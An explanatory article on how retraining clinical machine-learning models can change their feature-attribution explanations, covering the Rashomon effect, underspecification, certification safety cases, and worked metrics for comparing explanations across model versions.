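# Explanation stability across model retraining, and the choice between accuracy and interpretability in certified AI

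## Retraining, explanations and certification

Some hospitals use a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of dying during a stay, and they retrain it periodically to keep its estimates accurate for new patients. Suppose one hospital retrains its model after six months, and the new version separates high-risk from low-risk patients exactly as well as the old one. The old version's main risk factors were age, blood lactate and a recent stay in intensive care, but the new version's are oxygen saturation, the number of earlier admissions and age. Staff on the wards have noticed no change in the patients. This example is hypothetical, but *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Connecticut hospital system that trains its mortality model every six months and plans to shorten the interval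 to three or four months.

Explanation stability is how much a model's explanations stay the same after it is retrained. It matters most when someone outside the development team has to approve the model, because that person may have approved its explanations as well as its error rate.

The pattern is easy to produce on a small scale. Bertsimas and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to different random resamples of one synthetic dataset, using the same ten features. They scored the models by AUC, which for a mortality model is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The two models reached 0.790 and 0.795, but the three most important features were 8, 12 and 13 in the first and 8, 12 and 17 in the second. A third model, given only the ten features the others lacked, still reached 0.780.

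### What retraining involves

Retraining means fitting a model again, on the same or updated data, to replace the one in use. Models are usually retrained because of drift. Patients, record-keeping and medical practice change, so a model trained on old records gradually fits new ones less well. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two years of emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia, then simulated six more years of use, covering 455,496 visits. The mix of presenting complaints differed markedly from the training data in every quarter but one. Without retraining, the model's forecast of the beds needed was off by an average of 7.42 beds a day. Retraining every six months cut that error to 4.02 and raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893.

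Developers use the word "retraining" for several operations. The smallest is a change of seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. In neural-network training, the generator sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a new seed gives a new model from the same data and design. A new data batch adds recent records without changing the training procedure. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing model's parameters, often on a narrower set of examples, so the new version keeps much of the old one. A full refit discards the old parameters and estimates them all again. A scheduled hospital update is often a full refit on a larger batch, and it may also use a new seed if the model has random elements.

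Another, milder remedy is recalibration, which adjusts only the overall level of predicted risk, or the level and the spread. *Learning from drops*, a review of prediction models in cancer research, describes it as the first in a series of progressively larger updates. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared such updates in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They took a 14-predictor score from a 2015 survey of American school students and updated it for four later surveys. With only 250 newly labelled records, a full refit lowered the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043, and adjusting the level alone did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. Recalibration leaves every coefficient unchanged or multiplies them all by the same factor, so the ranking of reasons cannot change. It is therefore fair to ask whether a full refit is necessary before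 worrying about its effect on explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. The main example here is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and which borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Take a model whose average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, knowing only the age moves the prediction to 16%, knowing only the lactate level moves it to 20%, and knowing both moves it to 30%. Age adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 8. Lactate adds 10 or 14, so its value is 12. Together they make up the 20 points that separate this patient from the average. In general, for a set *N* of *n* features, with *v(S)* the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, the value of feature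 *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many patients gives a ranking for the whole model, and a hospital's list of "main risk factors" is usually such a ranking. SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method computes it after training, for a model that nobody can read directly. Williams and colleagues present a SHAP ranking for their quarterly retrained model, but the chart pools all six years. It is a reasonable summary of what mattered over that period, but it cannot show whether the ranking changed between versions.

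A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the explanation might be that the model would have placed a patient in the low-risk group if her oxygen saturation had been four points higher. Loan applicants and patients may find this more useful than a list of numbers because they learn what would have to be different to get another result.

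An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read its structure. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes models small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a short decision tree or an additive model that draws one curve per feature and sums the results. The explanation matches the model by construction, but it can still change when the developer refits the model.

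### What explanation stability is, and what it is not

Researchers use "stability" for several properties, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation stability | The model, through retraining | The patient and the explanation method | The new version gives the same reasons for the same patient |
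| Robustness to input changes | The patient's data, slightly | The model | Two nearly identical patients get similar reasons |
| Repeatability | Nothing | Data, code, seed and hardware | The procedure yields the identical model again |
| Correctness | Nothing | Model and patient | The reasons match how the model works, or how the disease does |

Much of the literature calls an explanation stable if similar cases get similar explanations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) collects definitions of this kind. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score stability under small input noise separately from stability across successive checkpoints or retraining seeds. They are right to separate the two. If a linear model's explanation is its list of coefficients, that list is the same for every patient, so no change to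 the input can alter it, but refitting the model can replace half of it.

Fixing the seed reproduces one model but does not show that a nearby training run would produce the same explanations. Repeatability is still the more tempting substitute, because a developer can secure it by fixing the seed and recording the software and hardware. In *EvoXplain*, a single-author preprint, Bensmail (2026) trained a neural network 200 times on each of five splits of a public income dataset, changing only the seed within a split. Mean accuracy was about 0.853 throughout. When Bensmail grouped the SHAP results by similarity, two groups appeared in every split, and the reported entropies imply that the smaller one held between a third and two-fifths of the runs. A developer who had fixed the seed would have seen results from the same group on every rerun, with no sign that the other existed.

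An explanation's correctness is separate from its stability, and can mean either that it is faithful to the model or that it is true of the world. A method that printed "age, lactate, blood pressure" for every model would be perfectly stable and worthless. If two versions of a model work differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. Bensmail declines to call either group of explanations the right one, and Sengupta and colleagues present their scores as a complement to checks on faithfulness and correctness.

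The stability of post-hoc explanations also depends on the explanation method as much as on the model, so a claim that "the model's explanations are stable" is incomplete unless it names the method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three image classifiers on chest X-rays and compared heat maps, which mark the regions that contributed to a diagnosis, from before and after. They used only the 2,430 images that every network had classified correctly both times. They measured stability as the area that both maps highlighted divided by the area that either did. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 under one heat-map method (0.777 against 0.699) but lower under another (0.643 against 0.690).

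### The Rashomon effect

Retraining a model can change the explanations for its predictions without reducing its accuracy because, for many datasets, many different models are about equally accurate. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident.

Breiman's first example is a linear regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gives three possible equations, which use variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; variables 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and variables 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Analysts who each saw only one of these equations would reach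 confident but quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

Two of Breiman's other examples correspond to kinds of retraining. The first is a change of data: when he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and grew a decision tree again, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. The second is a change of seed. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, using different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman explains that when many good models have similar error, a slight disturbance makes the fitting procedure switch from one to another, and the new model may have a very different form.

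Later writers gave the collection of such models a name. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform approximately as well as the best. In symbols, if *L(f)* is the error of model *f* and *f\** is the best model in the class *F*, the set is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^{*})+\varepsilon\}$$

Someone has to choose ε, the largest difference in error considered too small to matter. A larger ε admits more models and usually a wider range of explanations.

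It is less clear how widely the effect applies. Rudin links it to noise, arguing that many models tie for best when the same facts can precede different outcomes, as with deaths in hospital, and that the effect may be weaker in tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's essay, emphasises flexibility and argues that the problem is more pronounced in models with many more degrees of freedom. Both can be true, since noise and flexibility may each increase the number of good models. Rudin also argues that if a noisy problem has a large set of good models, some of them are likely to be simple enough to read, whereas Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. If she is right, the large set of good models that lets explanations drift would also let a developer choose a readable one.

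### Certification and the question for a reviewer

Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that a product meets stated requirements. The decision is based on evidence about a particular version of the product, including test results, design documents and records of the developer's working methods.

A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect. For the hospital model, the main claim might be that nurses can safely use the score to decide whom to check first. The smaller claims could be that the model ranks patients well, supported by a test on unseen records; that it relies on clinically sensible factors, supported by a SHAP ranking that physicians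 have examined; and that nurses can spot a bad score, supported by a trial in which they saw the explanations. Bensmail points to AMLAS, a method for building such arguments about machine-learning components, as an approach that requires justification beyond predictive accuracy.

A reviewer who approved the old version can carry over the statement of intended use to the new one, along with the documents on data collection if the developer has changed nothing there. Accuracy must be measured again, which is easy once suitable test records exist. The claim that the model relies on sensible factors is harder to carry over, because the physicians examined a ranking that no longer describes the model, and the nurses in the trial practised on explanations that they will no longer see. If the developer had shown in advance that retrained versions give closely similar rankings, and had specified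 the attribution method, as Elangovan and Ting urge for regulatory submissions, the reviewer would have some grounds for letting the physicians' judgment stand. Otherwise that judgment applies only to the version they saw, and the hospital has to reconvene them at each retraining or drop that part of the argument.

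## Why retraining changes an explanation

Whether the physicians need to meet again after a retraining depends partly on why the risk factors changed. They should know if patients have begun to die of different causes, but if the ranking changed because of a new random seed, they would be reviewing a difference produced by chance.

Retraining a model can change its explanations for five reasons: duplicate features, random choices during training, new or resampled data, new training settings, and real change in the world. A reviewer should want to see the effects of real change. Random choices carry no information about patients, and duplicate features let those choices alter the explanation more. New data and new settings can cause either informative or arbitrary changes. When a change is arbitrary, the fault lies in the training procedure, not in an explanation that accurately reflects it.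 Some explanation methods also add random variation when the model stays fixed, but all five causes here act by changing the model.

### Redundant features

Suppose a hospital predicts how far a patient's blood pressure will fall after a drug. The model has two inputs, the dose that the doctor prescribed and the dose that the nurse gave, and the two are almost always equal. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two doses, each expressed as a difference from its average, and suppose that blood pressure falls by one extra unit for each extra unit of dose. A linear model of the extra fall is

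$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

When the doses are equal, the prediction is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, so any weights that sum to 1 predict equally well. A natural attribution for a linear model multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, and common versions of SHAP reduce to the same formula. For a patient whose doses are both 2 units above average, four of the possible models give these results:

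| Weights (prescribed, given) | Prediction | Attribution to prescribed dose | Attribution to given dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 2 | 6 | −4 |

In the last model, the dose that the nurse gave appears to raise blood pressure.

Ridge regression is a standard way to pick one of these models. It adds a penalty proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂² to the error that fitting minimises. That sum of squares is 1 for the first two models, 13 for the last and 0.5 for the even split, which is the lowest value possible when the weights sum to 1. (A small penalty pulls the sum of the weights only negligibly below 1.) Ridge therefore gives attributions of (1, 1) on every refit.

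Ridge makes the answer unique, but the attributions it gives, (1, 1), are wrong. Only the dose that the nurse gave can affect the patient, so the correct attributions are (0, 2). Ridge would also give (1, 1) if only the prescription mattered, because the even split comes from the squared terms in the penalty, not from the records.

A different version of SHAP also gives (1, 1), but it does so by inferring the unknown feature from the known one. Either dose is enough to determine the prediction, so the two share the credit equally whatever the weights are. This explanation is stable, but it credits a feature whose weight may be zero, and it would hide a switch from the first model in the table to the second.

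*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, extends the problem from weights to rankings. In the paper, a ranking is faithful if it matches the order of importance in the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. Suppose the prescribed dose is more important in one possible model and the given dose is more important in another. A complete ranking must put one first, say the prescribed dose. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

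The proof is short because it assumes that good models disagree about the ranking, so no single ranking can match them all. A companion theorem is more informative because it shows when good models must disagree. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, a developer can take any model and feed it the two columns in the opposite order. The altered model has the same expected error, but the two features' attributions are swapped. So for every good model that ranks the first feature higher, an equally good one ranks the second higher.

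The result is limited because real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable. When Caraker and colleagues simulated correlated features with symmetric roles in the data, the features' order differed in about half of all pairs of models, but it never changed when the roles were asymmetric, even at a correlation of 0.95. For a ranking to flip, then, the two features must be about equally useful to the model as well as correlated. A developer who will accept ties can avoid the conflict, and can produce ties by averaging attributions over many trained models.

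### Random choices during training

The random seed can determine which of two redundant features an explanation ranks as more important. Gradient boosting, a common method for hospital records, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on the prescribed dose, adding the dose actually given does little to reduce the remaining errors, so the prescribed dose tends to stay more important. A different seed may train the first tree on a different random subset of patients, which can make the dose actually given rank higher instead.

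Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the leading feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as its partner, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 5.3. In their simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. A random forest grows its trees independently, so such leads tend to average out.

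Neural networks have more sources of randomness. Many different sets of weights give a low error, and the starting weights and the order of the training batches affect which set a run reaches. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these three sources. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying only that source, and then trained another 100 with all three varying. They did this on three tabular and two image datasets. They compared explanations between pairs of networks that assigned the same class to the same input, measuring the share of the most important features that the two had in common.

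On the tabular data, new starting weights generally reduced that share more than a new batch order or new dropout choices did. Changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the starting weights alone, which suggests that initialisation accounts for most of the variation. The differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues used one network design for tables and another for images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the design explains this.

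### Same labels, different gradients

Many explanations of neural networks rely on the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes as each input increases slightly. A saliency map, for example, is the gradient at a particular input. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that two networks can give every patient the same label without having similar gradients.

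Their theorem concerns a classifier that assigns one of two labels according to the sign of a score *h(x)*. Let *g* be any unrelated function of the same inputs, provided that it is continuous, has upper and lower bounds and is piecewise differentiable (it has a gradient except at the joins between pieces). Let *d(x)* be the distance from *x* to the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is another classifier with a score *ĥ* such that

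$$\operatorname{sign}\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}h(x)\ \text{ for all } x,\qquad \nabla\hat h(x)=\nabla g(x)\ \text{ whenever } d(x)>\varepsilon/2$$

The two classifiers agree on every label, but outside a thin strip along the boundary the second one has whatever gradients *g* has.

The proof builds *ĥ* from *g*. Where the original label is positive, it adds a constant to *g* large enough to make it positive throughout. Where the label is negative, it subtracts a constant large enough to make *g* negative throughout. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a function's slope, so the gradients are still those of *g*. The function would now jump at the boundary, so inside the strip the proof multiplies it by 2*d(x)*/ε, which falls smoothly to zero at the boundary. The multiplier is positive everywhere else, so no label changes.

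A model's gradient can depend entirely on a feature that has no effect on its labels. Suppose a model labels patients high-risk when lactate, *x*₁, is above average and low-risk when it is below, and let *g* be the sine of age, *x*₂, on some suitable scale. Except for patients very close to the boundary, the new score is sin(*x*₂) + 1.1 for high-risk patients and sin(*x*₂) − 1.1 for low-risk patients. Because the sine lies between −1 and 1, it never changes the sign of the score, so the label still depends on lactate alone. But the gradient is (0, cos *x*₂), so a saliency map would give all the importance to age and none to lactate.

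An attribution based on the gradient at a single point is therefore weak evidence about what determines the label. Methods that compare inputs that are farther apart are less prone to this problem. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the patient's data. If that line crosses the boundary, it passes through the strip where the score changes sign, and lactate gets credit. SHAP would also credit lactate in this example, because it compares the score with and without the lactate level.

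The theorem also guarantees only that the models' labels match. Two models with identical scores throughout a region would have identical gradients there. Black and colleagues suggest that models with the same labels are likely to have a similar loss, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In the lactate example, accuracy is unchanged, but the new score varies only with age within the high-risk group, which could easily worsen the AUC or the calibration. A hospital that tests the risk estimates themselves would reject many of the models the construction allows.

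Such models can exist without ordinary training finding them. However, Black and colleagues found large differences without deliberately constructing models to differ. On a German credit dataset, networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

### Why the usual test cannot separate the models

Developers normally check a retrained model by measuring its performance on a test set, a random sample of records they kept out of training. In the dose example, this check can't help choose the weights, because the two doses are equal in the test records, as they were in the training records. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give identical predictions and errors. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. The models' predictions differ only for a patient whose prescribed and given doses differ. If the doctor prescribes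 2 units above average and the nurse gives only the average dose, the three models predict an extra fall of 2, 0 and 1 respectively, and only the prediction of 0 is right.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use underspecification to give a general account of why models fail in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. The idea is close to the Rashomon effect, and they cite earlier work on Rashomon sets. They emphasize that a test set drawn from the training distribution estimates average error on that distribution, so a developer cannot use it to distinguish models that differ mainly on cases that are rare or absent there. A developer who selects on that error alone is choosing arbitrarily among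 the models with similar error.

Genetics provides a real version of the dose example. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear (one almost determines another), so researchers often group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. The scores did about equally well on a British test set. Their errors varied much more on people outside that population, and were only weakly correlated with their errors on the British set (a rank correlation of 0.135).

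For their hospital example, the researchers trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury, using records from a dataset of 703,782 patients and five random seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 performed similarly on the ordinary test set. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions, although these changes should barely have affected a model that relied only on the patient's physiology. One network reacted far more strongly than another that differed only in its seed. The seed therefore partly determined how much a model relied on hospital routine and how much on the patient's physiology.

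D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data lead the model to use the wrong feature. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, every retrained version would probably use them. Retraining with several seeds can expose only reasons that vary from run to run, so it would miss a bad reason that all the runs share.

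Later research has extended the idea from predictions to explanations. Caraker and colleagues present their theorem as the idea's consequence for feature rankings. Apicella and colleagues found that the number of models with nearly equal accuracy was a poor guide to how much those models' explanations differed. On tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest networks within a given distance of the best accuracy, but those networks had the least similar attributions.

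### New or resampled data

A scheduled update usually brings new records, and even records from an unchanged population differ by chance. In the dose example, suppose now that the two doses differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, and that blood pressure varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1. With weights that sum to 1, the model can be rewritten as

$$f(x)=x_2+w_1(x_1-x_2)$$

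Only the small differences between the doses carry information about *w*₁. With *n* patients, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/(0.05√*n*). For 400 patients the standard error is about 1, so two samples from the same population can easily give weights near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Switching between these weights typically changes a prediction by only 0.05 units, far too little to notice against the ordinary variation. The hospital would need 40,000 patients to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

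Black and colleagues found that leaving a single record out of training also changed a neural network's attributions. On most of their datasets, though, a new random seed changed the top five features more.

Rare outcomes and missing data probably make explanations even less stable. Caraker and colleagues simulated data with 20 pairs of correlated features. The order of 7 pairs was unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, but all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In another simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. They suggest that a rare outcome provides less evidence to constrain the model, and this explanation would apply to most hospital mortality data.

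A changed explanation may be a correction. If a hospital retrains its model on ten times as many patients, for example, the new weights are likely to be closer to the truth. Apicella and colleagues cite 2023 work by Poiret and others that found explanations became more consistent as the training set grew. A change of similar size deserves less trust when the two models were trained on equally large samples from the same population.

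### New settings

When developers retrain a model, they often re-tune its hyperparameters, the settings they choose before fitting, such as the strength of a penalty or the depth of a tree. They usually pick the settings that do best on a validation set, and when several do almost equally well, a few new records can change which ones they pick.

The new settings can then change the explanation on their own. Lasso regression, for example, replaces the squares in the ridge penalty with absolute values. The sum of absolute weights is 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty no longer favours an even split. When two features are nearly identical, lasso often keeps one and drops the other. Switching from ridge to lasso could therefore change the attributions from (1, 1) to (2, 0) even if the patients and the accuracy stay the same. Similar effects may occur in much larger models. Apicella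 and colleagues cite 2024 research by Bogaert and others in which language models with similar performance but different hyperparameters could give substantially different explanations for the same text.

Freezing the settings would remove this cause but not the others. Caraker and colleagues varied the learning rate, depth and number of trees in a boosted model, and for features with a correlation of 0.9, no combination brought the rate of reversals between seeds below 47%. The developer can at least trace a change of settings and record the reason for it. But the resulting change in the ranking reflects the developer's choices, and a physician could easily mistake it for information about patients.

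### Change in the world

Sometimes the explanation changes because drift has made the old one untrue. D'Amour and colleagues note that signals from hospital routine are likely to change over time, so a kidney model that relied on the timing of tests would need different weights after a change in the timetable, and its explanation should change too.

A single update can change an explanation in both real and arbitrary ways. Suppose the hospital switches to a stronger preparation of the drug, so that each extra unit of dose lowers blood pressure by 1.5 units instead of 1. For the patient 2 units above average, the attributions to the prescribed and given doses might go from (2, 0) to (0, 3). The rise in the total from 2 to 3 is real, and any accurate model would show it. The shift from the prescribed dose to the given dose is arbitrary, because the data still barely distinguish the two. A reviewer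 who looked only at the ranking would notice the arbitrary shift and miss the real increase. Adding up the attributions of near-duplicate features before comparing versions would avoid that mistake here, but it would also hide any real change in which of the two mattered.

A ranking can also shift gradually without any real change. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times in sequence on synthetic data, adding only a little noise to the data each time. By the 31st round, the rank correlation with the original ordering had fallen from 1 to 0.18. To recognise a real change, a developer first needs to know how much the explanations vary without one. If changing the seed on last year's records already swaps lactate and oxygen saturation in the ranking, the same swap after this year's update is not evidence that the patients are different.

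## How two explanations are compared

A developer can retrain the model several times on the same records to see how much its explanations vary without any real change. There are several ways to measure this variation, and the same pair of explanations can look reassuringly similar on one measure and alarmingly different on another.

Suppose a mortality model puts a patient's risk score 1.00 above the average, on some scale. A retrained version gives the same score but divides it differently among five features:

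| | Age | Lactate | Oxygen saturation | Blood pressure | Earlier admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| New model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Earlier admissions have risen from fifth place to second, and lactate has fallen from second to fourth. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the old and new lists of attributions, and *d* is the number of features, which is 5 here.

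The formulas work equally well on a ranking for the whole model. But that ranking averages over patients, so lactate can become more important for some and less important for others without changing its rank. A developer who claims that each patient will get the same reasons has to compare the explanations patient by patient.

### Comparing amounts

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

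$$D(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Three attributions changed, by 0.11, 0.01 and 0.12, so the distance is √0.0266, or about 0.163. Identical explanations have a distance of 0, and there is no upper limit. The distance is in the units of the model's output, so it suits explanations that people read as amounts, such as "lactate adds 10 points to this patient's risk."

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 thought that attribution values from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. This objection applies much less to comparing a model's explanations before and after retraining, if the developer explains both versions with the same method and on the same output scale.

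Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the two lists and disregards their overall size:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity here is 0.2489/0.2622, or about 0.95, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure is useful when the scale has changed for an unimportant reason, such as the new version's scores all being twice as large. It is a poor choice when the total matters. When the stronger blood-pressure drug raises a correct attribution from (0, 2) to (0, 3), the cosine similarity is exactly 1, so a developer who relied on it would miss the real change.

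### Comparing rankings

People often read an explanation as a short list of features. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they used, and 18 also paid close attention to the order of those features. The interviews were about different explanation methods applied to one model, but the answers concern how people read a list, so they should also apply when explanations are compared across retraining.

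Spearman rank correlation uses only each feature's position. If *r*ᵢ is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Lactate moved two places, blood pressure one and earlier admissions three. The squares add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that ρ is the natural measure of stability when someone combines several rankings by averaging the ranks. It suits decisions that depend on the whole ranking, such as which measurements a hospital could stop collecting. With 50 features, it is less suitable for a list of main risk factors, because a reshuffle among the 40 least important features can lower it a great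 deal.

Top-*k* Jaccard overlap applies to the short list itself. If *A* and *B* are the sets of the *k* features with the largest absolute attributions,

$$J_k=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For *k* = 3, the lists share age and oxygen saturation and contain four different features in total, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.50. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared features by *k* instead, which gives 0.67. Either version suits a display that names three risk factors in no particular order. Both are weak at the cut-off. If the third and fourth features are almost tied, a trivial change in their attributions can affect the score as much as a large one.

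Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed it in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* for comparing incomplete lists, such as search results, with more weight on the high ranks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use this version for complete rankings:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{d}A_d$$

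*A*ₗ is the share of features that the two top-ℓ lists have in common, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller *p* puts more weight on the top of the list. In the example, the shares for lists of one to five features are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. Hwang and colleagues set *p* to 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.8 here and gives a result of 0.85. This measure suits ranked lists whose readers pay most attention to the first few entries.

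### Signs and counterfactuals

A feature can keep its rank and reverse its meaning. One of the data scientists described an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against it. Sign agreement is meant for such cases. As *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines it, it is the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists with the same sign:

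$$\mathrm{SA}_k=\frac{|\{i\in A\cap B:\operatorname{sign}(a_i)=\operatorname{sign}(b_i)\}|}{k}$$

All the attributions in the example are positive, so the top-3 sign agreement is 2/3. If the new model had given oxygen saturation −0.20 instead of 0.20, the sign agreement would be 1/3, but the Jaccard and rank-biased overlaps would not change, because both rank features by absolute size. Sign agreement suits explanations used to tell someone whether a fact helped or hurt.

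A counterfactual explanation needs a different test, because its user wants to know whether the suggested change still works. Let *x*′ⱼ be the altered input that the old model placed in the desired group for case *j*, and let *f*ₙₑw be the retrained model. For *n* such counterfactuals, the share that still work is

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{j: f_{\text{new}}(x'_j)=\text{desired group}\}\bigr|$$

Suppose both models in the example are linear and the patient's score is 0.15 above the threshold for high risk. In the old model, returning lactate to its average would lower the score by 0.21, and returning oxygen saturation to its average would lower it by 0.20, so either change would have put the patient in the low-risk group. In the new model, the change in oxygen saturation still lowers the score by 0.20, but the change in lactate lowers it by only 0.10. One of the two counterfactuals still works,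 so *V* is 0.50. Some people may need no change under the new model, and the developer should count them separately, because their counterfactuals can succeed for a reason unrelated to the advice.

### How much agreement is chance?

A value of 0.95 or 0.50 means little until the developer knows what unrelated explanations would score. For the example, one simple comparison is to shuffle the new model's five attributions among the features at random:

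| Measure | Example | Average after random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 0.163 | 0.35 (root mean square) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.30 | 0 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Top-3 sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactuals that still work | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.50 between two top-3 lists is only slightly above chance when there are five features. Two random lists would share one feature with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.6 and all three with probability 0.1. These cases give overlaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the expected overlap is 0.46. With 50 features, the expected overlap would be only 0.04, and 0.50 would be strong evidence of agreement. Longer lists also raise the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.68 for top-4 lists from five features.

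*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) examines 15 measures that researchers had used to compare sets of selected features. It lists five properties that a good measure should have, including a fixed range, a maximum reached only when all the sets are identical, and a constant expected value when features are selected at random. None of the 15 measures has all five properties, and Jaccard overlap lacks the constant expected value.

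Their own measure compares any number of lists at once. Suppose *M* training runs each produce a list, and let *p̂*_f be the share of runs in which feature *f* makes the list and *k̄* the average length of a list. Then

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

The variance *s*²_f is 0 for a feature that appears in every list or in none, and largest for one that appears in half of them. The denominator is the average variance expected if every run picked its features at random. The measure is therefore 1 when all the lists are identical, and it averages 0 under random selection.

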